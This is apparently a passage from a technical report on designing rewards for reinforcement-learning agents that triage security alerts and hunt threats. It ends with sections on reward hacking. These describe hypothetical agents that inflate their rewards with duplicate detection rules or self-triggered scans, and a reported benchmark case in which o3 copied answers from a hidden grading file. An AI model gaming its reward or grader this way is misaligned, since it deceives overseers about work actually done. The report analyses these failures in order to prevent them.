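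| Agent's choice and result | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Defers, and the analyst changes the priority to critical | 9 |
| Defers, and the analyst changes it to high | 7 |
| Defers, and the analyst changes it to medium | 5 |
| Defers, and the analyst changes it to low | 3 |
| Defers, and the analyst changes it to normal | 1 |
| Defers, and the analyst leaves it unchanged | −5 |
| Accepts the priority | 0 |

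Accepting a priority gives a reward of 0 whether it is right or wrong, so the agent never receives a penalty for missing a critical alert. This is realistic, since in live use nobody would have checked the alert, but it makes the other reward values very important. Suppose an alert marked as normal has a 10% chance of being critical. The expected immediate reward for deferring it is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.6, so the agent should accept the "normal" label. Deferring has a positive expected reward only if the chance is above about 36%, which seems far too high a threshold for a possible critical attack. Jalalvand and colleagues did not tune the values for their experiments, and they note that users can change them.

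They tested the system on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic, and on CICIDS2017, which Tong and colleagues also used. The simulation covered 12 weeks, with an average of 400 alerts an hour and one analyst who could spend 48 minutes of each hour on reviews. A critical alert took 4.5 minutes to review and a normal one took 1 minute.

On UNSW-NB15, the classifiers alone gave 1,344 critical alerts the wrong priority. A fixed rule, which deferred an alert whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed, reduced this to 1,154, while L2DHF reduced it to 197. L2DHF's deferrals fell by 37% between the first and last 500 hours. Some of that decline probably came from less exploration, since the share of random choices fell from 75% at the start to about 7% at the end.

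On CICIDS2017, L2DHF processed only 63% of the critical alerts because the analyst's time often ran out. It gave all of those the right priority. The rest kept the classifiers' priorities, which were right about 62% of the time. Overall accuracy on critical alerts was therefore about 86%, still well above the fixed rule's accuracy of about 60%.

All the feedback came from the datasets' labels rather than from human analysts, so it was never wrong. Jalalvand and colleagues explain that training with real analysts would take too much of the analysts' time. At 14 deferrals an hour for 12 weeks, they would have to do about 28,000 reviews. The results show that an agent can learn when to consult a perfect expert. With real analysts it might do much worse, as reinforcement learning did in Kim and Dán's simulations. L2DHF also saves each verdict and applies it to later matching alerts, so one mistake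 could repeat many times.

### ContextBuddy: learning what analysts look up

An agent can also learn from the steps analysts take before reaching a verdict. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that learns which information analysts request for different alerts and suggests what to examine next. They had no records of real analysts' requests, so they trained reinforcement-learning agents to act as analysts.

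Each simulated analyst could request groups of data, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic, before a classifier gave a verdict. A verdict that matched the dataset's label earned a bonus of 10 points if the classifier was confident and 5 if it was less so, while deciding without requesting anything lost 5 points. Each new type of information earned 0.2, minus 0.02 for the request, and repeating a request lost 0.5. Becoming more confident earned further rewards.

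ContextBuddy then learned to imitate these agents. In the most successful version, a second neural network learned to distinguish ContextBuddy's sequences of requests from those of the simulated analysts, and ContextBuddy learned to make the two harder to tell apart. It was therefore rewarded for resembling an analyst, not for finding attacks. It did best when it learned from three kinds of simulated analyst, perhaps because their habits differed.

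When the simulated analysts used its suggestions, their F1 rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other. They accepted a suggestion only if it made the classifier more confident. In about 15 cases, accepting the suggestion turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, so confidence is also an imperfect proxy for correctness.

Singh and colleagues then tested ContextBuddy with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts under each of three conditions. When they saw all the data, they got 34 of 52 alerts right and took an average of 187 seconds per alert. When they saw only the data that ContextBuddy selected, they got 45 right and took 142 seconds. When they could switch between the selection and the full data, they again got 34 right, but this condition always came last, so they may have been tired.

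This is encouraging evidence that selecting data well helps beginners, but much weaker evidence about experienced analysts, who may already know what to ignore. The researchers also chose the alerts so that the classifier had misclassified half of them, which makes the scores a poor guide to accuracy under normal conditions.

Singh and colleagues suggest collecting real records by logging which sources analysts consult while they work with AI assistants. These logs could capture local knowledge that no public dataset contains, but an assistant trained to imitate these logs would not learn to suggest sources that the analysts never open.

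## Paying for outcomes or for intermediate steps

ContextBuddy's simulated analysts earned points for a correct verdict and for each new type of information they requested. Designers add such intermediate rewards because a reward for the final result alone can be too rare to learn from. Suppose an agent can name the account an intruder used only after choosing the right query at each of three steps. If it picks at random from ten queries at each step, it succeeds about once in 1,000 hunts. With six steps, it would succeed about once in a million. If each right query earned a bonus, the agent would be rewarded for its first choice in about one hunt in ten.

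An agent given bonuses for intermediate steps learns to collect them, whether or not they lead to the result. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a program that was rewarded for progress towards a goal while learning to ride a bicycle. It learned to ride in loops, collecting the reward over and over. A hunting agent might similarly run query after query and never reach a verdict.

One way around this is to keep the sparse final reward but first train the agent on successful examples. *HarnessSQL* (2026) does this for agents that answer questions by querying databases, though not in security. The agent learns to imitate 2,512 episodes in which a teacher reached a verified answer. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Episodes with verified answers are scarce in threat hunting.

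### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can safely add. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as an estimate of how far the hunt has got. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus that is positive when it moves to a more promising state and negative when it moves to a less promising one. Adding this bonus to the ordinary reward provably never changes which policy is best, whatever potentials (scores for how promising each state is) the designer picks.

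The short hunt from the start of this report shows why. It had three queries with a penalty of 1 each and a reward of 10 for a correct verdict, with γ set to 1. We can set the potential to 0 at the start, 2 after the grid query, 4 after opening machine 5, 6 after finding the parent process, and 0 when the hunt ends.

| Action | Ordinary reward | Bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run the grid query | −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 |
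| Open machine 5 | −1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Look up the parent process | −1 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1 |
| Give the correct verdict | 10 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The bonuses cancel out, so the careful hunt still returns 7, and guessing immediately still averages 5. But learning is easier, because each useful query now gives a reward of 1 straight away instead of a penalty of 1. An agent that repeats a query and learns nothing stays at the same potential, so it receives only the penalty.

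The cancellation works for any γ. Over a hunt of T steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves:

total bonus = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

*PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on electronic circuit design that uses the same method, gives this proof. If the last potential is 0, the total bonus depends only on where the hunt started, which the agent can't influence. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps around a loop may still earn positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its total bonus by looping.

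If a flat bonus of 2 for every query replaces the potentials, each query earns a net 1 and the three-query hunt returns 13. A fourth query raises the return to 14, even if it is pointless. An agent with an allowance of 25 queries should use them all and collect 35, and an agent without a limit should never give a verdict. A flat bonus below the penalty of 1 would avoid endless querying, but the agent would still be penalized too little for each query. *I2C-GRPO* also gives a flat bonus for asking a question, although its training scores one step at a time and so never adds the bonuses up.

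Capping the bonus for intermediate steps limits how much an agent can gain from useless ones. *CTI-REALM*, the benchmark for writing detection rules, gives 5% of its total score for running at least two successful queries. A third query earns nothing more, but an agent could still run two useless ones to get the 5%.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the problem. They traced some well-known failures of reward design to such bonuses.

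*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the last potential must be 0. Suppose each query subtracts 2 from the reward, so that the careful hunt returns 4 and guessing, which returns 5, is the better policy. If the designer forgets to reset the potential after the verdict, the careful hunt keeps its bonuses totaling 6 and returns 10, which accidentally makes it the better policy. A designer who wants that result should change the ordinary reward instead.

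Choosing useful potentials is harder than applying the formula. In theory, bad potentials don't change the optimal policy, but they can slow learning. In a hunt, potentials would have to reflect the evidence collected so far, since the agent doesn't know where the intruder is. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the whole history of states, which suggests a score for the accumulated evidence could work. Someone would still have to decide how much each piece of evidence is worth.

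### Early experiments with rescaled penalties

The theorem is about the best possible policy, which training may never find. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023), an early paper from a group at the Alan Turing Institute, shows how much this matters. It used CAGE 2, a competition in which an agent defends a simulated company network. The network has separate sections for users' computers, company servers and operations. The attacker starts on a user's computer and tries to disrupt the operational server.

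The agent loses 0.1 or 1 point when the attacker controls a machine, depending on the machine, and 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server. It also loses 1 for restoring a machine, which interrupts legitimate work. The researchers retrained the competition's winning agent with altered rewards, 15 times for each version, and scored every version with the original penalties.

Dividing all the penalties by ten can't change which policy is best, and it made no significant difference to the result against an attacker who already knew the network's layout. But against an attacker who had to explore, the average score over 100 steps fell from −17.0 to −43.7. Increasing the larger penalties while leaving the smallest at 0.1 gave a similarly poor −42.2. Multiplying all the penalties by ten did no significant harm.

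Neither small positive rewards for steps without a penalty nor a curiosity bonus, which an agent earns for reaching situations it predicts badly, brought a significant improvement. The study mostly shows that training is sensitive to the size of the reward values. It couldn't show whether the original penalties were good, because it also used them to measure performance.

### Sparse and dense rewards on a simple network

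*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) introduced a score separate from the reward. The experiments used the Yawning Titan simulator, with 2 to 50 machines connected in a line. The attacker enters at one end, attacks in 90% of steps and never fails. The defender can scan the network or restore a machine. In some experiments, it can also place a decoy in advance to block an attack.

The attacker and defender both move in each step, and the reward depends on the state at the end. If the attacker compromises a machine and the defender restores it in the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. The ground-truth score also counts machines compromised partway through the step, so if three are compromised at that point and two at the end, the score is three.

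The researchers compared three rewards:

- sparse positive: 1 point when no machine is compromised
- sparse negative: minus 1 point when every machine is compromised
- dense: minus 1 point for each compromised machine

They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and settings and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The table gives the average number of compromised machines in the 50-machine network.

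| Reward | Attacker moves first, no decoys | Defender moves first, no decoys | Defender moves first, with decoys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 12.68 | 1.36 |
| Dense | 7.68 | 8.30 | 8.42 |
| Sparse negative | 19.72 | 26.48 | 24.33 |

The best possible score in the first column is 0.90, because the attacker takes a machine in 90% of steps before the defender can respond. Defenders trained with the sparse positive reward reached this score on networks of every size, while those trained with the dense reward reached it only on networks with two machines.

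The middle column, where the defender moves first and has no decoys, is the exception. Any machine the attacker takes is still compromised at the end of the step, so the agent can earn the sparse positive reward only when the attacker does nothing, which happens in 10% of steps. In this setting, the dense reward did better on networks of 10 machines or more. With decoys, steps could again end with no machine compromised, and the sparse positive reward did better again.

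### More rewards, more timings and a second network

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. It added a sparse reward with both a positive and a negative part, and a more complex dense reward with penalties for the defender's actions. It also randomized who moves first, which can let the attacker move twice in a row. This is more realistic, since a real attacker doesn't wait for a turn.

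These are the results with decoys, averaged over all network sizes and move orders. The last column shows how much an agent's reward fluctuated during training, in thousandths.

| Reward | Compromised machines, average | Compromised machines, worst 5% of episodes | Fluctuation in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse, positive and negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 0.08 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 0.11 |
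| Dense with action penalties | 6.21 | 6.52 | 2.45 |
| Dense | 6.29 | 6.60 | 2.33 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 0.09 |

The first two rewards led to far fewer compromised machines, including in the worst episodes. They also did better when a deep Q-network replaced PPO, the actor-critic algorithm used for the results in the table. The difference in stability is harder to interpret. Dense rewards cover a much wider range of values, which could explain some of the larger fluctuations, and agents trained with the sparse negative reward were stable but defended badly. Repeated training runs also varied about as much under the plain dense reward as under the sparse positive one.

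Every agent did worse when timing was random. With 50 machines, the 25 agents trained with the best reward still left an average of 18 compromised, compared with 31 to 33 for the dense and sparse negative rewards. Yet the best of those 25 agents averaged only 0.94, so a team would need to train many agents and test them all.

Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards push agents towards worse strategies, but dense rewards can also make the best strategy harder to learn, even when they favour it. When the attacker moves first, restoring the captured machine straight away leaves the network clean at the end of every step, which earns the maximum under both the sparse positive and the plain dense reward. Yet in the 50-machine network with decoys, all 25 sparse positive runs found an optimal policy and none of the plain dense runs did. The researchers mostly used default training settings,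 so careful tuning might narrow the gap.

The argument about bad incentives fits their second network better: MiniCAGE, a corrected and faster version of CAGE 2 with 13 machines. Its standard reward subtracts 0.1 for each step a user's computer is compromised and 1 for restoring it, so restoring it carries the same penalty as leaving the intruder there for ten steps. The agents trained on this reward mostly restored company servers and let the attacker reach them, as this comparison per 100-step episode shows.

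| | Sparse positive reward | Standard dense reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compromised machines, average per step | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5% of episodes | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Administrator access to users' computers | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Administrator access to company servers | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Machines restored | 66.3 | 85.6 |

The agent trained with the sparse reward kept the attacker mostly on users' computers and used fewer restorations, even though restorations were not penalized. But its average advantage was small, its worst episodes were worse, and the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. Bates and colleagues consider it untenable to protect that server by giving up the company servers, but doing so might be acceptable for a factory that stops whenever the operational server does. The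 paper's general claim that sparse rewards give lower-risk agents therefore holds on the simple network but not on this one.

(The 2023 study called the CAGE 2 penalties sparse and the 2026 study calls them dense. The words are relative, and it's safer to look at what the agent actually earns points for.)

### From defending a network to searching its logs

The agents in all three studies defend simulated networks. They restore machines and place decoys, but they never search logs or form a hypothesis. In Yawning Titan, they receive a list of which machines are compromised, which is what a threat hunter is trying to find out.

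"Sparse" also means something different in the two settings. A Yawning Titan agent that keeps the network clean can earn its reward in all 100 steps of an episode, whereas a hunter rewarded only for the final verdict gets one reward per hunt. These results are therefore poor evidence that a verdict-only reward would work for long hunts.

The methods should transfer to threat hunting better than the rankings. A team training a hunter in a simulator can repeat the training, score each run on a measure other than the reward, such as the number of intruders found, and report the worst results. The CAGE 2 example is also a reason to be careful with hunting rewards that combine query penalties with bonuses for evidence, because the agent will trade one against the other according to their relative sizes.

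### Partial credit in ExCyTIn-Bench

A reward closer to real investigation comes from *ExCyTIn-Bench*, in which an agent answers questions by querying security logs. Its designers, Wu, Velazco and colleagues, staged eight attacks in the Microsoft cloud environment of a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs. They made the questions as follows:

1. For each attack, they draw an incident graph that links every alert to the accounts, machines, network addresses and other items named in it.
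2. They pick two alerts. Items from the first provide the background to the question, and one item from the second is the answer. They choose items far from the other alert, so that the path between them is longer.
3. A language model writes the question and a step-by-step solution that follows the shortest path through the graph.

This produced 7,542 questions, of which the paper uses 589 for testing. (*CT0* (2026), which describes a security model tested on some of them, counts 599 in the current public test set.)

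A correct answer scores 1. If the answer is wrong, the scoring program checks it for intermediate findings from the solution and adds up the credit for each one present. The finding one step before the correct answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.4² = 0.16, then 0.4³ = 0.064, and so on.

One solution in the paper has three steps. The first is that somebody collected account data on a machine called vnevado-dc. The second is that a suspicious operation then came from a proxy, a relay that hides the sender's address. The third identifies the user behind this activity, whose ID is the answer.

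| What the agent submits | Score |
|---|---:|
| The correct user ID | 1 |
| A wrong ID, with the proxy's address and the machine | 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56 |
| A wrong ID, with the proxy's address | 0.4 |
| A wrong ID, with the machine | 0.16 |
| Nothing before the turns run out | 0 |

The partial credits can't add up to more than 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67, however long the path is, so a correct answer always scores higher. The agent collects them only once, when it submits, so it can't earn more by repeating queries.

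The agent keeps the partial credit after a wrong answer, though, so the credit isn't a potential-based bonus and can change the best policy. Suppose an agent has found the machine and the proxy and has few turns left. It can submit now for a certain 0.56, or keep looking and risk running out of turns with nothing. If its chance of success is below 56%, it should submit now, whereas if only correct answers were rewarded, it should keep looking.

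The scoring also depends on the agent's written answer, not its queries, so an agent that found the proxy but didn't mention it gets no credit. In the paper's main tests, a language model judges the answers, and it accepted one that listed two account identifiers when only one was right. Accepting such an answer is sensible in testing, since a short list helps an analyst, but during training it could teach an agent to list every account it has seen. *CT0* accepts only an exact match and separately checks that the answer appeared in a query result, which makes lucky guesses easier to spot.

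In the latest version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has the best average score, 0.606. The score includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean the model answered 60.6% of the questions correctly. An experiment with the older GPT-4o is closer to threat hunting. When the researchers removed the tables of alerts and left only the raw logs, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. Each question still began with information from an alert, so the agent had a starting point that a hunter may lack.

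Wu and colleagues propose the score as a training reward but report no reinforcement learning with it. They trained GPT-4o to imitate 253 successful investigations, but its score fell on two attacks kept out of the training, from 0.293 to 0.241 on the first and from 0.364 to 0.091 on the second. The second attack has only 11 questions, so that drop amounts to about three answers.

### Practical advice and its limits

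Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) collected advice from a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and government in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. They recommend starting from the purpose of the defence and documenting how the reward serves it. They say rewards should be simple and ideally sparse, given only for a few states that match the goal and that the agent can reach. They warn against detailed bonuses that treat different kinds of harm as equal, such as the loss of a user's computer and the loss of an important server.

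Hicks and Bates also advise checking what happens on the network, including which machines the attacker reaches and where the defender acts, because a high reward shows only that the agent is good at earning the reward. Their advice seems sensible, but they also wrote the studies above, so their preference for sparse rewards is not independent confirmation of the results.

Sparse rewards fail when the agent rarely earns them. Bates and colleagues say that theirs worked partly because each episode began with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent started at the goal and had to stay there. A threat-hunting agent starts far from the answer. Hicks and colleagues suggest training on small networks before larger ones, and a hunting agent could likewise start with short investigations, but path length in the incident graph is only a rough guide to difficulty. Average scores on *ExCyTIn-Bench*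 fell from 0.347 for paths of length one to 0.237 for length five, then rose to 0.328 for length seven, perhaps because the logs contain shortcuts that the graph doesn't show.

Sparse rewards also fail when they depend on a bad outcome that the agent is learning to prevent. Bates and colleagues explain the poor results of the sparse negative reward this way. Suppose 1% of training hunts contain an intruder and the agent's only reward is a penalty for missing one. If the agent misses half of the intruders, it gets a penalty in one hunt out of 200. Once it misses only a tenth, it gets a penalty in one hunt out of 1,000, so further improvement is slow.

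Rewarding every correct verdict would provide plenty of feedback, but because intruders are so rare, an agent could again score well by never reporting one. A trainer can prevent this by putting intruders in half of the simulated hunts, but the agent will then greatly overestimate how often intruders appear on a real network.

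## What an agent learns when paid for alerts, closures or speed

A reward for correct verdicts works badly when intruders are rare, so a designer may instead use metrics that a SOC already tracks, such as alerts confirmed, cases closed and minutes per case. These provide frequent, quick feedback, but each can reward an agent for ignoring an intruder.

Suppose an agent has ten hours. Its queue holds 100 routine malware alerts, and confirming each one takes six minutes and averts a loss of 1. The queue also holds a strange login by a service account, which is an account used by software rather than by a person. Investigating the login takes five hours. There is a 20% chance that the login is an intrusion that would cause a loss of 1,000, and we assume the investigation would reveal the intrusion in time to prevent the whole loss.

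The agent can spend all day on malware and confirm 100 alerts, or it can handle 50 malware alerts and investigate the login, for an expected 50 + 0.2 = 50.2 confirmations. If it is rewarded for confirmations, it earns about twice as much from the malware-only plan. But the mixed plan averts an expected loss of 50 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 250, compared with 100 for the malware-only plan.

Stronger suspicion wouldn't change the agent's choice, because the mixed plan would bring only 51 confirmations even if the login were certain to be an intrusion. Judged by loss averted, the login is worth five hours whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 5%.

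### What makes a proxy hackable

Reward hacking means that optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the first and second reward functions. In the example, J₁ is the loss averted, J₂ is the number of confirmations, π is the malware plan and π′ is the mixed plan. The malware plan averts less loss than the mixed plan (100 < 250) but produces more confirmations (100 > 50.2), so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

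Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

Allowing random policies can make a proxy reward hackable. Suppose the agent earns 1 for investigating the login and nothing for anything else, and has three plans: the mixed plan, the malware plan and doing nothing. These avert losses of 250, 100 and 0 and earn proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 0, so the proxy never ranks a worse plan above a better one. A random policy that follows the mixed plan 30% of the time and otherwise does nothing averts an expected loss of 75, less than the malware plan, but earns an expected proxy reward of 0.3 while the malware plan earns 0. The proxy is hackable once this policy is included,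 because it ranks the policy above a plan that averts more loss. Agents often use random policies during training because they need to explore.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce those two policies, so a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. This definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some existing policy, and calls such a proxy hackable if fully optimising it would do worse on the true reward than that policy. If analysts currently follow the mixed plan, confirmations are hackable by this definition too, since an agent trained on them would avert 100 instead of 250. If analysts only handle malware,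 the agent would do no worse than they do.

### Confirmed alerts and severity points

The table compares the malware plan and the mixed plan with a third plan, in which the agent spends one minute on each of the 101 leads and closes them all as harmless. A confirmed malware alert earns 3 severity points because its severity is medium. A confirmed intrusion from the login earns 1 because the detector rated the login as low severity.

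| Measure | Malware only | Malware and login | Close everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confirmed alerts | 100 | 50.2 | 0 |
| Severity points | 300 | 150.2 | 0 |
| Closed cases | 100 | 51 | 101 |
| Average minutes per case | 6 | 11.8 | 1 |
| False positives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss averted | 100 | 250 | 0 |

Only the last row ranks the mixed plan first.

An agent rewarded for confirmed alerts is likely to work through those it can confirm quickly and reliably, and leave the slow or doubtful leads that threat hunters exist to pursue. Weighting each confirmation by severity would fix this only if the weights were much further apart than usual. Even if the detector rated the login as critical and a critical alert earned 30 points, investigating it would bring an expected 6 points and use time in which the agent could earn 150 points from malware alerts. The agent would choose the login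 only if confirming it earned more than 750 points, or 250 times as much as a malware alert.

A designer could go further and use the estimated loss as the weight, but the agent's choice then depends on that estimate. If the loss from the intrusion would be 100 instead of the estimated 1,000, the mixed plan averts only 70 and the agent should have stayed with the malware. Detectors also assign severity before anyone has investigated, so an attacker who keeps to low-severity activity still escapes attention. Letting the agent revise the severity after its investigation would fix that, but would also let it raise its own reward by exaggerating the severity.

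### Closed cases and closing time

If every closed case earns a point, the best policy is to close all 101 leads without reading them. Rewarding only correct closures requires someone to check them, and attacks are so rare that closing everything would still earn almost the full reward. Penalizing the agent when people reopen a case helps only with the mistakes that people notice. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports a case in which training led a language model to dismiss more attacks.

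A reward for short closing times has much the same effect. The mixed plan nearly doubles the average time per case, so the agent will probably learn to avoid the login or close it after a glance. Chapman (2026), writing about incident management in general, objects in *Why incident resolution time isn't something you should target* that incidents involve different kinds of work. A fixed target may be trivial to meet for a faulty configuration change and impossible for a cascading failure.

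The fix would be to set a separate time target for each kind of case. That works for malware alerts, which resemble each other, but a strange login may have no comparable cases on which to base a target. The agent could also earn more reward by assigning cases to categories with generous targets, or by splitting one long investigation into several short ones.

Human teams have the same problem. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote about it in a 2026 blog post. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, he warned that counting tickets (individual cases) or timing their closure can push analysts to dismiss alerts as false positives instead of investigating them. Risky Bulletin's *UK NCSC blasts SOC metrics* quotes him as saying that the agency has seen promising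 SOCs "rendered entirely ineffective" by badly chosen and applied metrics.

Other practitioners describe similar trouble. Dan Basile, who headed the SOC of the Texas A&M University System, set out to track as many metrics as possible. TechBeacon's *4 lessons from SOC metrics* reports that grading analysts on closing speed could lead them to pick the easiest issues, and that ranking them by how often an issue proved to be a significant incident could penalize them for investigating.

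*How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) summarizes interviews with security analysts. Many mentioned ticket counts and time per ticket, but quickly added that these numbers don't measure what matters. One analyst noted that better tools may make a team's numbers look worse, because they may produce fewer false positives or alerts that take longer to handle.

None of these accounts measures how many more attacks a team misses after its managers start counting tickets, but they are consistent with each other and with the arithmetic above.

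Chismon prefers to measure how long a SOC takes to detect an attack and how long it takes to respond, but even these measures can mislead. Suppose a team has found four intruders, each after two days, so its average detection time is two days. A hunter then finds a fifth who has been inside for 200 days. This is the team's most valuable discovery, but it raises the average to 41.6 days. An agent rewarded for a low average therefore has an incentive to leave long-standing intruders alone.

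In Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*, Chismon also notes that real attacks should rarely get far enough to measure. He therefore recommends simulated attacks, whose start time the testers know.

### Few false positives

An agent can avoid all false positives by never reporting anything. A designer would probably notice that, but less extreme versions of this behavior are harder to spot. Suppose the five-hour investigation of the login ends with a 60% chance of an intrusion. If the agent may report a lead only when it is at least 90% sure, it has to dismiss this one, even though dismissing it has an expected loss of 600.

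The standard fix is to penalize the agent for missed attacks, but on a live network the trainer can apply the penalty only to attacks that somebody eventually finds. A large penalty can also bring back the false positives, as it did on simulated traffic in the study by Sahay and colleagues.

Reducing false alarms may not be a team's most urgent need. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites a study by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not see false positives as a primary issue. They pointed instead to mismatches within the organisation, including managers who focused on metrics while analysts cared about usable tools and practical constraints.

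Another way to discourage false alarms is to penalise the agent for every intervention, but this can distort the score. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits the network-defence simulator used in CAGE 4, a later competition in the same series as CAGE 2. The simulator deducts one point from the defending team for each command to restore a machine, even when it discards the command because the agent responsible is still carrying out an earlier one. The reward tables in the competition's instructions don't list this penalty.

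Rice and colleagues compared KEEP, a published defender trained by reinforcement learning, with a defender that followed handwritten rules. By KEEP's own criterion, 65.2% of the rule-based defender's restorations were correct, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's, and the rule-based defender recovered more machines. Yet it scored about 333 points lower, almost entirely because of the penalty for issuing commands. When the researchers held each command until the agent was free, the two scores no longer clearly differed. Most of the original gap came from how often the defenders issued commands rather than how well they protected the network.

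### Alerts raised by the agent itself

An agent rewarded for raising alerts will probably learn to flag as much as possible. The extra alerts waste time and also hide real ones. In Tong and colleagues' simulation, 143 inspections caught the web attack 43% of the time. Doubling the false alerts of that type would reduce the detection rate to about 24%.

Human teams can also produce too many alerts. Chismon warned that counting detection rules encourages analysts to write as many as they can, which produces more ineffective rules and false positives.

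*Sigma-Hunter* (2026) trains small language models to write these rules in Sigma, an open format for describing suspicious log activity. The paper reports that general-purpose models often write overly broad rules, and that a rule with correct syntax may still have weak detection logic. A reward for correct syntax would therefore be another poor proxy for how well a rule detects threats.

An agent rewarded only for alerts that turn out to be real could still exploit the reward if it can write rules or start scans, because those actions give it some control over which alerts exist. There seems to be no published case of a hunting agent doing this, so the next two examples are based on reasoning about incentives.

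Suppose the agent in the ten-hour example writes nine near-copies of its malware rule. Each infection now raises ten alerts, all genuine. The first takes six minutes to confirm and the others four seconds each, so each infection takes 6.6 minutes. In ten hours the agent handles 90 infections and confirms 900 alerts. Its reward is nine times as high as before, while the loss averted has fallen from 100 to 90.

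A scan could also inflate the number of closures. Scanning machines for weaknesses can look like the start of an intrusion, so an agent that scans 500 machines might set off an alert on each. Because it knows the cause, it can close each alert in one second, or all 500 in a little over eight minutes. If it spends the rest of the day on 98 malware alerts, it closes 598 cases instead of the 100 it would have closed without the scan, and its average time per case drops from six minutes to one. Every closure is correct, so checking a sample for mistakes would find none.

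The agent can learn these behaviors without planning them. If it happens to create a duplicate rule or run an unnecessary scan while exploring, and the reward goes up, training will make that action more likely.

A designer can count each incident once, however many alerts it raises, and exclude alerts that the agent's own actions caused. But new detection rules are also one of the most useful results of a hunt. Chismon counts the alerts and security improvements that an analyst proposes afterwards as part of a hunt's output, even when the hunt finds no intruder. An agent that gets no reward for its own rules has no incentive to write a rule that would catch the next intruder. Rewarding only the rules that a person approves avoids this problem but gives the team more work. A limit on each rule's false-positive rate would at least keep out the noisiest ones.

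### Reward hacking in trained language models

Shortcuts of this kind appear when language models work with tools. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could solve either honestly or by taking shortcuts. The models worked in a closed environment that recorded every command and every file they read or changed.

In one of the log-searching tasks, the model had to find the identifiers of certain events in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the files in the task folder, found a grading-system file that the task description had not mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two steps. The answers were correct, so a reward based on the answer alone would have given full credit to a method that is useless on a real network.

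Thaman's most relevant comparison is between two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then refined V3 mainly by having it imitate examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. On the log tasks, the rates were 0.8% and 14.0%.

The difference is large and appears in all four groups of tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the rest of the two models' later training also differed. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to high rates of shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were also trained with it, used no shortcuts on the standard tasks, and their rates on harder versions were 1.8% and 1.2%. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

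Thaman also tested simple precautions, such as hiding the grader's files, checking each step and protecting the files that affect the score. Together they reduced the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant change in how often the models succeeded. A hunting agent's trainer could similarly keep the attack schedule and the labels where the agent can't read them. This would not stop the agent from writing duplicate rules, because it can do that without access to the grading system.

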